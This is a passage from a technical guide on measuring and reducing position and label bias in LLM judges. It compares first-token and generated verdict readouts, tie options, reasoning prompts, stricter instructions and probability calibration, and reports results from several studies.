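By the same logic, a prompt that ends with "I will choose Option" should have no space after the last word, and the evaluator should read the probabilities of " A", " B" and " C". If only one version of the prompt ends in a space, comparing results with and without the prefix would mix the effect of the prefix with that of the space. Labeling the options with digits instead of letters can avoid the problem. In *Mind the Gap*, Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.21% either way with digits, because its tokenizer always separates the space from the digit.

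## Reading the verdict from the first token or from the full answer

Two evaluators can give the same judge the same prompt and still record different verdicts, because there is more than one way to extract the answer. The extraction method can greatly change the measured position bias if the judge would not have started its reply with a label, but it makes little difference otherwise.

### Three ways to extract a verdict

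Suppose an evaluator runs the sample prompt without its answer prefix. For the first token, the judge gives "Both" a probability of 70%, A 12%, B 6%, C 2% and everything else 10%. The three common procedures then work like this:

| Procedure | What the software does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing label probabilities | Reads the probabilities of A, B and C and takes the largest | A |
| Constrained decoding | Blocks every token except A, B and C, then lets the model generate | A |
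| Generating and parsing | Lets the model write "Both answers are correct, but the second shows its working, so I choose B", then searches the text for the verdict | B |

Constrained decoding changes the logits before the software picks a token. AWS Neuron's *Structured Outputs and Tool Calling*, a guide to running models on Amazon's chips, describes a mask that gives blocked tokens a probability of zero, so the labels share the whole 100%. If A then has 60%, B 30% and C 10%, the software picks A at temperature 0. This gives the same result as comparing the label probabilities, provided each label is a single token.

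Both procedures produce a verdict even if the judge was about to write something else. Villuri and colleagues call this a forced read. Its appeal is that the evaluator never has to handle an unusable reply.

Generating and parsing a full answer takes more compute than reading the first token, and it can fail. The answer usually contains both labels because it compares the texts, so the parser has to look for a phrase such as "the answer is B". The evaluator also needs a rule for answers without a verdict. The code behind *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* recorded them as ties in pairwise comparisons, which would inflate the tie rate of a judge that often fails to finish.

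### What common tools do

Some users run a forced read without knowing it, because the tool's settings determine the procedure:

- **LM Evaluation Harness**, a framework for running benchmarks, has both kinds. According to LM Evaluation Harness' *Concepts & Architecture*, the task type `multiple_choice` compares the log-probabilities of the options, while `generate_until` has the model write text. The default is `generate_until`, as LM Evaluation Harness' *Task Configuration Reference* shows.
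- **AlpacaEval** changed its procedure between versions. The original judge wrote a reply, which the software parsed. In version 2.0, the judge outputs one token, and the software turns the label probabilities into a graded preference.
- **vLLM**, a program for running open models, offers constrained decoding. vLLM's *Structured Outputs* describes the current setting, a list named `choice` under `structured_outputs`. It replaces the older `guided_choice`, which restricted the output to "exactly one of the choices".

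The harness's multiple-choice mode can also put a tie option at a disadvantage. EleutherAI's *Multiple Choice Normalization* explains that the standard accuracy score adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an option, which favors short options. Suppose the tie option is a phrase of four tokens, each with a probability of 60%. The phrase then has a probability of 13%, so a single-letter option with a probability of 20% scores higher. A one-letter tie label avoids this problem.

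### Forced reads and position bias

In earlier work on multiple-choice questions, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that first-token readouts were more biased toward particular options than written answers were. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found written answers to such questions more robust to prompt changes. The exception was a Mistral model whose first token matched its written answer, which made the two readouts about equally robust.

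Villuri and colleagues compared the two readouts in pairwise judging. They used Qwen3 in three sizes (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters), Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. The pairs came from JudgeBench (620 pairs of mostly technical answers) and LLMBar (419 shorter comparisons about following instructions). The prompt offered no tie option and ended by asking for exactly one character.

For the first-token readout, the researchers took the label with the higher logit as the verdict. For the generated readout, they let the judge write up to 500 tokens and searched the text for an explicit decision. If they found none, they tried again with a limit of 1,500 tokens.

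They also measured the compliance rate, the share of pairs on which the judge's most likely first token was a label in both orders. The last column below uses the first token when it was a label and the generated verdict otherwise:

| Judge | Test set | Labels | Compliance rate | Flip rate, first token | Flip rate, mixed readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | LLMBar | X/Y | 100% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
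| Llama-3.1-8B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 99.8% | 58.2% | 58.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | JudgeBench | X/Y | 97.1% | 54.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 88.5% | 65.8% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench | 1/2 | 67.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 66.3% | 87.5% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench | A/B | 66.1% | 84.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 50.6% | 73.1% | 51.1% |

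Compliance varied unpredictably with the benchmark, the answer labels and the model's size. Qwen3-8B's rate was twice as high on LLMBar as on JudgeBench, and its JudgeBench rate rose by 17 percentage points when the labels changed from X and Y to 1 and 2. With X and Y, the largest Qwen3 model had the lowest rate and the middle-sized one had the highest. Testers therefore can't rely on a rate from someone else's study, even for the same model.

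The two readouts differ only on pairs without full compliance. There were 924 of these that the researchers could analyse:

| | Forced read | After generation |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that flipped | 829 (89.7%) | 439 (47.5%) |
| Pairs that flipped only with this readout | 405 | 15 |

In 827 of the 829 flips under the forced read, the judge chose the first slot. Its answer was not yet determined, and the small difference between its label logits mostly reflected which text came first. When the verdict was read from the full answer, the flip rate was still close to the 50% expected from random choices.

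The overall error in the flip rate depends on how common such pairs are:

```
overstatement  =  share of non-compliant pairs
                  x (forced flip rate - generated flip rate on those pairs)
```

For Qwen3-8B with X and Y on JudgeBench, about 49% of the analysed pairs were non-compliant, and the rates on those pairs differed by about 45 points. Together, these figures give the 22-point gap in the table. If only 5% of pairs were non-compliant, a similar difference would add about 2 points to the gap.

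All 924 pairs came from Qwen3 models on JudgeBench. The published rates imply that about 700 came from Qwen3-8B, which judged the same test set with three sets of labels. Llama and Phi complied too often for the results to show whether a forced read would affect them the same way. The researchers switched off Qwen3's thinking mode. They tested no model above 8 billion parameters because the companies behind the strongest judges don't release those models' logits.

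### Why accuracy barely changes

The flip rate differed by up to 22 points between the two readouts, but accuracy differed by at most 6.7 points. In seven of the ten conditions, the accuracy difference was less than one point.

An example shows how this can happen. Suppose a judge can't tell which text is better on 100 pairs and sees each pair in both orders:

| How the verdict arises | Correct verdicts out of 200 | Accuracy | Flip rate |
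|---|---|---|---|
| The first slot always wins | 100 | 50% | 100% |
| Each verdict is a separate coin toss | about 100 | about 50% | about 50% |

A judge that always picks the first text is right in one order and wrong in the other, so its accuracy is exactly 50%. Random guessing gives the same accuracy, but swapping the order changes the preferred text half as often. Villuri and colleagues found that both readouts were also close to chance on the non-compliant pairs.

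A forced read is therefore more misleading for someone auditing a judge's position bias than for someone using its verdicts to compare two systems. But the comparison is fair only if each system comes first equally often. If system X always came first, a forced read would give X nearly all of the undecided pairs.

### When the first letter is not the conclusion

Even when the first token is a label, the judge may go on to choose the other text. In these cases, the judge opened with "X", compared the texts and concluded that Response Y was better. The researchers checked 300 compliant pairs per judge and compared the opening letter with the final verdict wherever they could parse one:

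| Judge | Pairs with a final verdict | Conclusion differs from first letter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 271 | 15 (5.5%) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 257 | 14 (5.4%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 285 | 8 (2.8%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 300 | 0 |

A judge with a high compliance rate can still contradict its first letter later in the answer, and an evaluator who stops it after one token will miss this. Phi-3.5-mini began with a label in both orders on 97.1% of pairs, but it contradicted its first letter about as often as Qwen3-4B did.

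Cappelletti and colleagues examined the token after the letter to catch replies in which "A" is only the English word. A full stop suggests a verdict, while a word such as "possible" suggests the start of a sentence. This check takes little compute, but it can miss replies in which the judge clearly answers with one letter and then gives a different verdict.

### A study in which the two readouts agreed

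Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found much less difference between readouts. They mainly studied whether different judges make the same mistakes, but they also compared forced and generated verdicts from Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini on RewardBench 2. Each model judged with two prompts. One asked it to choose directly between A and B, and the other asked it to score each text from 1 to 5, with the higher score winning.

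The verdict read from the first token matched the verdict read from the full answer in 96.96% of judgments. For individual judges, agreement ranged from 98.3% to 99.3% when they chose directly and from 92.0% to 97.7% when they gave scores. Accuracy differed by at most one percentage point between the two readouts.

This result suggests that a forced read would hardly have changed these judges' flip rates. An order swap gives each pair two verdicts, so if 1.7% of verdicts change, at most 3.4% of pairs can gain or lose a flip. But Hossain and colleagues showed each pair in only one order, so they didn't measure flips. For Qwen3-8B with X and Y on JudgeBench, the published flip rates imply that the readouts disagreed on at least 11% of verdicts.

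The choice of models may explain much of the difference. Hossain and colleagues didn't test Qwen3, and Phi-3.5-mini, the only model that both they and Villuri and colleagues used to compare readouts, was highly compliant in both studies. The tasks also differed. JudgeBench's technical questions may lead a judge to start working through the problem before it answers.

Hossain and colleagues checked that the valid answers had a combined probability of at least 0.1%, and only 6 of 21,510 judgments failed. This check is much weaker than requiring compliance, since labels with a combined probability of 1% would pass even though the judge would almost certainly have started its answer with something else.

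The lower agreement with scores may partly reflect how the researchers read them. In the generated readout, two equal scores meant no preference. In the forced readout, the researchers put a prefix such as "A=" before each score and averaged the numbers 1 to 5, weighted by their probabilities. Two such averages are almost never identical, so this readout produces a winner where the written scores might tie.

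### Using the whole distribution

Both readouts usually keep only the winning label, but the probabilities contain more information. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compared two ways of using them, the mode (the most likely answer) and the mean. To calculate the mean for a pairwise verdict, the evaluator counts a win for the first text as 1, a tie as 0 and a win for the second text as −1, then weights each by its probability:

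```
mean  =  p(first wins) - p(second wins)
```

If the first text has a probability of 40%, a tie 45% and the second text 15%, the mode is a tie but the mean is +0.25, a slight preference for the first text.

The researchers tested GPT-4o and three small open models on pairs from RewardBench and MT-Bench. The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons across pairwise judging and separate scoring. Much of its advantage came from breaking ties. When GPT-4o scored each RewardBench answer from 1 to 9 without written reasoning, the two answers had the same most likely score on 17% of pairs, and the mean picked the better answer on 72% of those.

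Every pair in this test had a preferred answer, so a tie could never get full credit. If two texts were equally good, even slightly uneven probabilities would move the mean away from zero and produce a winner. To allow ties, an evaluator has to treat a range around zero as a tie and choose that range using pairs known to be equal.

A probability near 50% isn't good evidence of a tie either. On 961 MT-Bench comparisons with several human votes each, GPT-4o's uncertainty in its pairwise verdicts correlated only weakly with human disagreement (0.19 with written reasoning and 0.27 without), and Llama-3.1-8B's uncertainty didn't correlate with it.

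The distribution is also useful when the two orders disagree. In the earlier log-odds example, the judge gave A 80% when X came first and 55% when Y came first. Taking the likelier letter each time produces a flip, with X winning the first order and Y the second. Averaging X's probabilities across the two orders, 80% and 45%, gives 62.5%, which favors X.

Combining the probabilities before picking an answer made a large difference for Llama-3.1-8B, which had strong position bias. With a tie option and written reasoning, its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 56.7% to 73.1%. GPT-4o, whose verdicts changed less with order, improved only from 88.1% to 88.4%.

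### Reasoning before the verdict

Written reasoning narrows a model's distribution over verdicts. In pairwise comparisons on RewardBench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's distribution averaged 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Reasoning also made GPT-4o's position bias more extreme. The researchers measured how far its preference moved when the order of the texts was swapped, where 1 is a complete reversal. The average change was about the same with and without reasoning (0.086 and 0.087), but the average squared change was 0.083 with reasoning and 0.037 without. Squaring leaves 0 and 1 unchanged and shrinks everything in between, so almost every change with reasoning was close to a complete reversal, which averaging the two orders can't resolve, while more of the changes without reasoning were partial.

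Even so, most judges were more accurate when they reasoned first. These results use the mean and combine both orders:

| Judge | RewardBench, with reasoning | RewardBench, without | MT-Bench, with reasoning | MT-Bench, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.6% | 90.5% | 87.3% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2% | 68.6% | 80.0% | 76.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.9% | 59.1% | 73.5% | 65.5% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 69.7% | 48.8% | 75.4% | 33.4% |

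Without reasoning, the three open models had to continue an answer prefix with a single token, so their results show how small judges perform when the verdict is read from that forced token. The researchers tried only one reasoning prompt for each setting. *Judging the Judges* (2026), unrelated to the similarly titled paper by Shi and colleagues, found that reasoning first was the best single strategy on LLMBar for its Claude, GPT-4o and Llama judges.

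### Choosing and reporting a readout

Villuri and colleagues recommend reading the first token and generating a full reply only when that token isn't a label. In their tests, this avoided 85.5% of the full replies. A tester can apply the method as follows:

1. **Measure compliance.** Generate one token at temperature 0 for each pair in both orders, and count the pairs where both tokens are labels. This requires no correct answers and no access to probabilities. In LM Evaluation Harness, the `is_greedy` value returned with each option gives the same information.
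2. **Generate where compliance fails.** Let the judge write a full reply in each order where the first token wasn't a label. Allow enough tokens for it to finish: a second attempt with the higher limit recovered 95% of the missing verdicts for Qwen3-8B but only 54% for Qwen3-1.7B. Count the remaining failures separately from ties.
3. **Check some compliant pairs.** Generate full replies for a few hundred of them and compare the first letter with the conclusion. If they often differ, generate full replies for every pair.
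4. **Report the details.** Give the readout, the compliance rate, the labels and the number of pairs without a verdict alongside the flip rate. Repeat the measurement after any change to the model, prompt, labels or task.

An answer prefix can raise compliance without helping the judge decide. The tester should therefore also measure compliance without the prefix and, for pairs where the judge does not start with a label on its own, compare the prefixed verdicts with full replies.

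## Changing the prompt: tie option, written reasoning and stricter instructions

Rewriting the prompt is usually the first fix to try for flips or false winners, because it doesn't require access to the model's probabilities or weights. An evaluator can let the judge declare a tie, have it write an analysis before its verdict, or tell it which differences to ignore. Each of these changes can reduce one fault while making another worse.

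### Adding a tie option

Zarei and colleagues repeated their summary comparisons with a tie option. The original prompt had told the judge to pick a marginal favourite even if the summaries seemed very close. The new one told it to answer "Equal" if it liked them equally. All figures are percentages:

| Judge | Layout | Flips, forced choice | Flips, tie option | Total disagreement, tie option | "Equal" verdicts |
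|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Article first | 28.0 | 24.0 | 37.7 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Summaries first | 45.9 | 42.1 | 42.8 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | Article first | 27.1 | 12.8 | 39.2 | 25.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | Summaries first | 48.6 | 32.3 | 57.2 | 17.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Article first | 25.2 | 14.3 | 38.6 | 20.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Summaries first | 23.7 | 18.1 | 31.4 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Article first | 53.2 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 0.0 |
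| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Summaries first | 32.7 | 30.8 | 30.8 | 0.0 |

Flips fell in seven of the eight settings, but total disagreement rose in six. With the article first, GPT-5-mini flipped on far fewer pairs, but it now declared a tie in only one order on another 26.4% of pairs. Such a partial tie is a milder contradiction than a flip because the two verdicts don't name opposite winners, but the judge's answer still depends on the order.

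DeepSeek-V3.1 used "Equal" on only one of 1,200 pairs with the article first, yet its disagreement rose from 53.2% to 69.8%. It chose the first slot in 84.5% of its verdicts, up from 75.6%. The new prompt both offered a tie and dropped the instruction to pick a marginal favourite, so either change could be the cause.

Random variation doesn't explain the increases that the researchers could check. In three repeated runs with the summaries first, GPT-5-mini's total disagreement was 57% to 59% with the tie option and 42% to 46% without it.

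### Separate criteria and written reflection

The researchers also tried the tie option with their separate questions about consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency. In some runs, the judge first wrote a "reflection" on each summary, a short analysis against the four criteria that named no winner. The judge saw only one summary when writing each reflection, and the researchers reused the same reflections in both orders, so the order of the summaries couldn't affect them.

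The next table shows total disagreement across all four criteria, in percent. The last column gives winner coverage, the share of pairs with the same winner in both orders, when the judge had both the tie option and the reflections:

| Judge | Layout | Neither | Tie option only | Reflection only | Both | Coverage with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Article first | 73.8 | 44.7 | 61.6 | 36.0 | 13.4 |
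| GPT-4o-mini | Summaries first | 82.2 | 61.1 | 63.2 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | Article first | 40.3 | 32.1 | 26.7 | 18.2 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | Summaries first | 49.9 | 52.8 | 34.5 | 27.8 | 13.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Article first | 32.8 | 19.1 | 40.9 | 11.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Summaries first | 34.1 | 21.8 | 39.2 | 12.1 | 23.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Article first | 40.3 | 35.6 | 45.1 | 18.1 | 23.2 |
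| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Summaries first | 37.5 | 48.0 | 30.9 | 13.0 | 29.2 |

The combination had the lowest disagreement in every setting, 44% to 65% below the "Neither" column. Used alone, the tie option increased disagreement in two settings, and reflection increased it in three.

Part of this reduction comes from a high baseline, because splitting the question into four criteria, without ties or reflection, had raised disagreement in seven of the eight settings. For GPT-4o-mini with the article first, it rose from 28.0% to 73.8%. The full combination still had lower disagreement than the original forced choice about overall preference in seven settings, but for GPT-4o-mini with the article first, disagreement was higher, at 36.0%.

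The fall in disagreement also has to be read together with winner coverage. For DeepSeek-V3.1 with the summaries first, 100 typical comparisons would divide like this:

| | Same winner in both orders | Tie in both orders | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 62.5 | 0 | 37.5 |
| Tie option and reflection | 29.2 | 57.8 | 13.0 |

The combination removed 24.5 disagreements, but it also removed 33.3 consistent winners. Fewer disagreements don't by themselves make a judge more useful, since a judge that always answered "Equal" would have no disagreements but would never pick a winner.

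A further rate helps to show whether the ties fell on the right pairs. It counts only pairs where the judge named a winner in both orders, and gives the share of those that flipped:

```
flip share of decided pairs  =  B / (B + C)
```

This share would have stayed about the same if the judge had assigned ties to pairs at random. For DeepSeek-V3.1 with reflection and the summaries first, adding the tie option reduced it from 30.9% to 6.9%, so the pairs that still had two winners were much more consistent. For GPT-4o-mini in the same layout, the share fell only from 63.2% to 51.3%, which is about what choosing winners at random would give.

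Averaging over the criteria hides large differences. With both changes and the article first, GPT-OSS-120b had a consistent winner on 66.3% of pairs for informativeness but only 7.9% for fluency. Many of the fluency ties may be correct, because modern language models rarely write clumsy sentences. But informativeness also had the most disagreement, with a median of 42.7% across the eight settings, compared with 4.0% for fluency. The judges became more consistent, but the study had no human ratings to show whether they also became more accurate.

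### Other forms of reasoning

Results for other kinds of reasoning are mixed. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* found that a thinking mode reduced position bias, but *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found the opposite for written reasoning in four small models that made economic choices:

| Model | Position bias without reasoning | Position bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
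| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.172 | 2.628 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.384 | 1.520 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.717 | 2.134 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.305 | −1.141 |

The sign gives the direction of the bias, so Qwen's bias grew and reversed direction. These numbers don't directly show how many choices flip, because reasoning also generally made the models' choices more deterministic. If it strengthened the effects of content and position equally, the number of flips would stay the same.

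In *Judging the Judges*, step-by-step analysis before the verdict raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human raters on MT-Bench by 7.3 percentage points. Reasoning alone produced no statistically significant gain for the other four judges. The study measured position bias only on identical answers, where it was already close to zero, so it doesn't show whether reasoning makes judges less likely to change their verdict when two different texts swap places.

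### Five ways to word the same question

Small changes in wording can matter as much as reasoning. *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing*, from pairwiseLLM, a software package for comparing pieces of student writing, reports a test of five forced-choice prompts on 190 pairs made from 20 short samples. The judge had to argue for each sample in turn under one prompt and look for faults under another. The test covered 15 combinations of model and thinking mode.

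Average consistency over the 15 combinations was between 87% and 89% for every prompt. Individual results ranged from 76.8% to 95.3%, and the best prompt depended on the model. The fourth prompt gave the highest consistency of the five for Kimi K2 (94.2%) and the lowest for Qwen3-235B (76.8%).

The prompt's wording could reverse the direction of the bias. The published rates imply that DeepSeek-V3 flipped on 24 pairs with the second prompt and favoured the first slot on all of them. With the third prompt, it flipped on 22 pairs and favoured the second slot on 20.

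Averaged over the five prompts, thinking modes had small effects on consistency, raising it by one to two points for three Claude 4.5 models and lowering it by four points for GPT-5.1.

The consistency figures and slot shares agree with each other, but the report's significance test is too weak. It checks whether the first slot won half of all 380 verdicts, and every consistent pair dilutes any bias by adding one win for each slot. For Claude Opus 4.5 with the second prompt and no thinking, the published p-value of 0.112 suggests no clear bias. Yet 18 of its 20 flips favoured the second slot, and a split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 2,500 tests. It would be better to apply the significance test to the flips alone.

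All five prompts included some form of instruction to disregard the order, so the test can't show whether that instruction helps. The samples also varied widely in quality, from a few simple sentences to a dense academic paragraph, which probably reduced the number of flips.

### A ladder of stricter instructions

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* tested stricter instructions against a different bias, a preference for answers that look well sourced. Its benchmark, TraceJudgeBench, pairs a plain answer with one that displays source titles, citation markers or quoted evidence. The researchers wrote five prompts of increasing strictness, all with a tie option:

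| Level | Instruction |
|---|---|
| 0 | Choose the better answer, or a tie if they are equally good |
| 1 | Don't prefer an answer merely because it looks cited or sourced |
| 2 | Ignore citation format, length and polish unless they affect correctness or add necessary information |
| 3 | Judge correctness first, and use completeness of support or reasoning only to break ties |
| 4 | Declare a tie if both final answers are correct, even if one has better support or reasoning |

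There were two sets of 100 pairs, and both answers in each pair reached the same correct conclusion. In the first set, the cited answer was only slightly more generic than the plain one, and human annotators mostly saw a tie. In the second, the cited answer left out or weakened a necessary step in its supporting evidence, and both annotators preferred the plain answer on 91 pairs.

On the near-equal pairs, the weaker cited answer won 50.5% of the time with GPT-5.5, 24.5% with DeepSeek V4-Flash and 10.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 under the level 0 prompt. At level 1, all three rates fell to zero, so the stricter levels could not lower them further.

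They did have a cost on the pairs with a real difference. This table shows how often each judge chose the better answer:

| Judge | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 91% | 71.5% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5% | 96.5% | 82.5% | 79% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 97.5% | 89.5% | 90% | 25.5% |
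| Gemma-3-12B | 100% | 99.5% | 97% | 43% | 52% |

Almost all the wins that the better answer lost became ties, and the worse answer rarely won on these pairs at any level. Usami and colleagues also found that their strict prompt turned small but real differences into ties.

The collapse at level 4 is unsurprising, because that prompt tells the judge to ignore differences in support and reasoning. The level 3 result is more worrying, because that prompt explicitly allows those differences to break a tie. Claude still declared a tie in at least one order on 42 of the 100 pairs, and people had called only about five of those pairs ties. The published rates imply that 27 of the 42 were ties in only one order, so the stricter prompt also made the verdict depend more on order.

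A test that used only obviously wrong answers would probably have missed this loss. The researchers report that the three commercial judges still mostly chose a correct answer over an incorrect one under the stricter prompts.

To find out which words mattered, the researchers rewrote some of the prompts and tried them with Claude on 50 financial questions. With two new versions of level 2, Claude chose the better answer 93% to 95% of the time, compared with 92% for the original. With a new version of level 3, it did so 91% of the time, compared with 94% for the original. When a version required a tie whenever the final answers matched, Claude declared a tie every time. Its choices depended most on whether the prompt let it count more complete reasoning as an advantage.

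### Removing the distraction before judging

The researchers also tried a two-step method called TRACE. The model first turns both answers into records with fixed fields, such as the final answer, supporting facts, links in the reasoning and missing support. It leaves out source titles and citation marks. It then compares the records without seeing the original answers.

With TRACE, the five judges chose the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of verdicts on the pairs with a real difference. TRACE also suppressed the preference for citations. When GPT-5.5 compared complete answers with and without citations, it chose the cited version in 371 of 400 verdicts under the level 0 prompt, but declared a tie in all 400 under TRACE.

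TRACE costs 5.3 to 5.9 times as much as a single call, and much of the judging may happen in its first step, because a record that lists missing support for only one answer practically determines the winner. The level 1 prompt achieved similar results on both sets of 100 pairs with one call, so an evaluator should try a mild warning first.

### When a tie is the right answer

The benchmark separates three kinds of tie: correct ties between answers that differ only in presentation, ties that miss a real difference, and ties on slight differences where people also mostly see a tie. In the third case, the judge's uncertainty may match people's.

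At least one annotator saw a tie in 96% of the near-equal pairs, so it was reasonable for the commercial judges to declare ties in 93% to 99.5% of their verdicts at levels 2 and 3. A judge that declared ties as often on the pairs with a weakened chain of evidence would be useless for that task, so evaluators need to report ties separately for each kind of pair.

### Adding "I don't know"

An "I don't know" option looks like a tie option but works differently. Choi, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, added one to multiple-choice questions and then ignored it when they read the answer, taking the most likely of the original options. Suppose a judge gives A 30%, B 25% and the extra option 45%:

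| Extra option | Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "The answers are equally good" | Take the most likely option | Tie |
| "I don't know" | Ignore it and take the most likely remaining option | A |

Ignoring the extra option doesn't change the ratio between A and B, so any improvement must come from the added words, which change the logits of A and B. The wording of the tie option also changed DeepSeek-V3.1's choices, but that judge became less consistent.

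For Choi and colleagues, the extra option helped. The accuracy of three open models rose on all three of their main test sets:

| Model | ARC-Challenge | MMLU-Redux | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 52.3% → 60.7% | 41.8% → 47.3% | 65.4% → 67.4% |
| Bloomz-7B | 43.9% → 48.9% | 28.0% → 29.5% | 58.5% → 64.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 67.4% → 69.8% | 46.4% → 48.6% | 63.6% → 66.8% |

How often the models chose each letter also came closer to how often that letter was correct. For Llama-3 on ARC-Challenge, the researchers' measure of the mismatch fell from 0.494 to 0.231, where zero is a perfect match.

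Accuracy depended on the wording of the extra option. When it read "I know the answer", Mistral's accuracy on MMLU-Redux fell from 46.4% to 9.7%. The gains were also less reliable in tests scored on the models' written replies. Claude 3 Haiku improved from 65.3% to 71.4% on ARC-Challenge but fell from 52.1% to 51.7% on MMLU-Redux.

Choi and colleagues didn't test judges that compare two texts. The method could be worth trying in a forced choice, since it takes only a few words and a tester can measure its effect by swapping the order of the texts. It can't fix tie avoidance, because the evaluator never accepts the extra answer as a verdict.

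### Choosing a change

The right change depends on the fault, and each change needs a second measurement to show what it cost:

| Fault | What to try | What should improve | What must not get worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips | A tie option together with written reflection on each text | Total disagreement and the flip share of decided pairs | Winner coverage, on pairs with a real difference |
| Winners between equal texts | A tie option and a statement of which differences don't count | Ties in both orders on pairs known to be equal | Correct winners on pairs with a small known difference |
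| Excessive ties | A milder instruction that names the differences that can break a tie | Correct winners on pairs with a known difference | Ties on equal pairs, wrong winners and flips |

The tester should first check how many flips are due to random variation and whether the slot or the label causes the rest. If the bias is towards a letter, new labels may be enough, as with the switch from A and B to P and N in the movie-review test. If it is towards a slot, moving the source text is easy to test. In a forced choice, putting the summaries first reduced DeepSeek-V3.1's flips but increased those of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini.

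To reduce false winners, the instruction should name the irrelevant difference as narrowly as possible. "Don't prefer an answer merely because it looks cited" still lets the judge reward better evidence, which an order to declare a tie whenever the conclusions match would prevent. Before making the prompt stricter, the tester should confirm that the winners are false. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, when GPT-5 named a winner between answers it had scored equally, it was correct most of the time.

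A model that declares too many ties may still be good at picking the better text. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, models compared search results of different relevance and declared ties on about 24% to more than 45% of pairs. When they named a winner, even the weakest model was right more than 85% of the time. The models may be less accurate on the tied pairs, which were often harder, so a tester who discourages ties should count how many of the new winners are correct.

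To test any of these changes, the tester should run the old and new prompts on the same pairs, in both orders. Gains of a few points mean little without repeated runs. When Zarei and colleagues added a tie option, the judges switched winners in 10% to 24% of the comparisons where they had named a winner under both prompts. For the two reasoning judges, most of this switching was variation between identical calls. If the tester tries several wordings, the final measurement should use new pairs, because the best score on the first set may be partly luck.

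## Correcting label and position preference in the probabilities or the model

An evaluator who can read a judge's label probabilities can estimate its preference for a position or label and remove that preference without changing the prompt. A developer with access to the model's weights can also change how the model processes the two texts, or retrain it. Researchers designed most of these methods for classification or exam questions, which have no "tie" answer, so a tie option must be handled separately at each step.

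### Dividing out the answer to an empty prompt

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, introduced a correction called contextual calibration. They showed GPT-3 a few film comments labelled Positive or Negative, then asked it to label the text "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label 50%, because there is nothing to judge, but GPT-3 gave Positive 61.8%. Contextual calibration treats that result as the bias of the prompt. It divides each label's probability by the probability the same label received on the empty input, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

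```
corrected(i)  =  ( p(i) / e(i) )  /  sum over all labels j of ( p(j) / e(j) )
```

Here p is the label's probability on the real input and e is its probability on the empty one. The researchers averaged e over three empty inputs: "N/A", a mask placeholder and a blank. The correction raised the accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by up to 30 percentage points.

To use the method on a judge, the evaluator replaces both texts with "N/A" and leaves the rest of the prompt alone. These numbers are invented:

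| | A | B | C (tie) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Real pair | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| Real divided by empty | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.50 |
| Corrected | 24% | 33% | 43% |

The uncorrected verdict is A. The corrected verdict is a tie, because the model assigned C more probability than it did on the empty prompt and assigned A less.

This only works if the empty prompt reproduces the bias on real texts, which it may not do when there are two texts. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) studied tasks in which a model compares a question with a sentence. When both were "N/A", the model favored "entailment", apparently because the two strings matched. A judge has the same problem with ties. Two empty texts are identical, so C (a tie) is the right answer, and a good judge might give it 80%, with 12% for A and 8% for B. Dividing the probabilities for the real pair above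 by those figures cuts C to 2% and makes B the winner. The correction treats a correct tie as a bias toward the letter C, so it will suppress ties in every other comparison.

Calibrating on blank texts can also cause errors in the opposite direction, and would probably make Llama-3.1-8B declare too many ties. In tests by Usami and colleagues, that model picked a winner every time it compared blank texts, although it declared a tie between two copies of an ordinary text.

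Zhou and colleagues proposed averaging each label's probability over a batch of real inputs and using that average in place of the empty prompt. This is reasonable for A and B if the batch contains every pair in both orders, since each text then appears equally often under each letter. Including both orders does not balance the tie label, C. Suppose a judge's averages are 50% for A, 45% for B and 5% for C, because few pairs are equal. Dividing by these averages would turn a pair with 70% for A, 22% for B and 8% for C into a tie, even though the judge clearly preferred A. The method needs no extra calls, but using it with a tie option means assuming that ties should be about as common as wins.

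### PriDe: estimating the preference from real items

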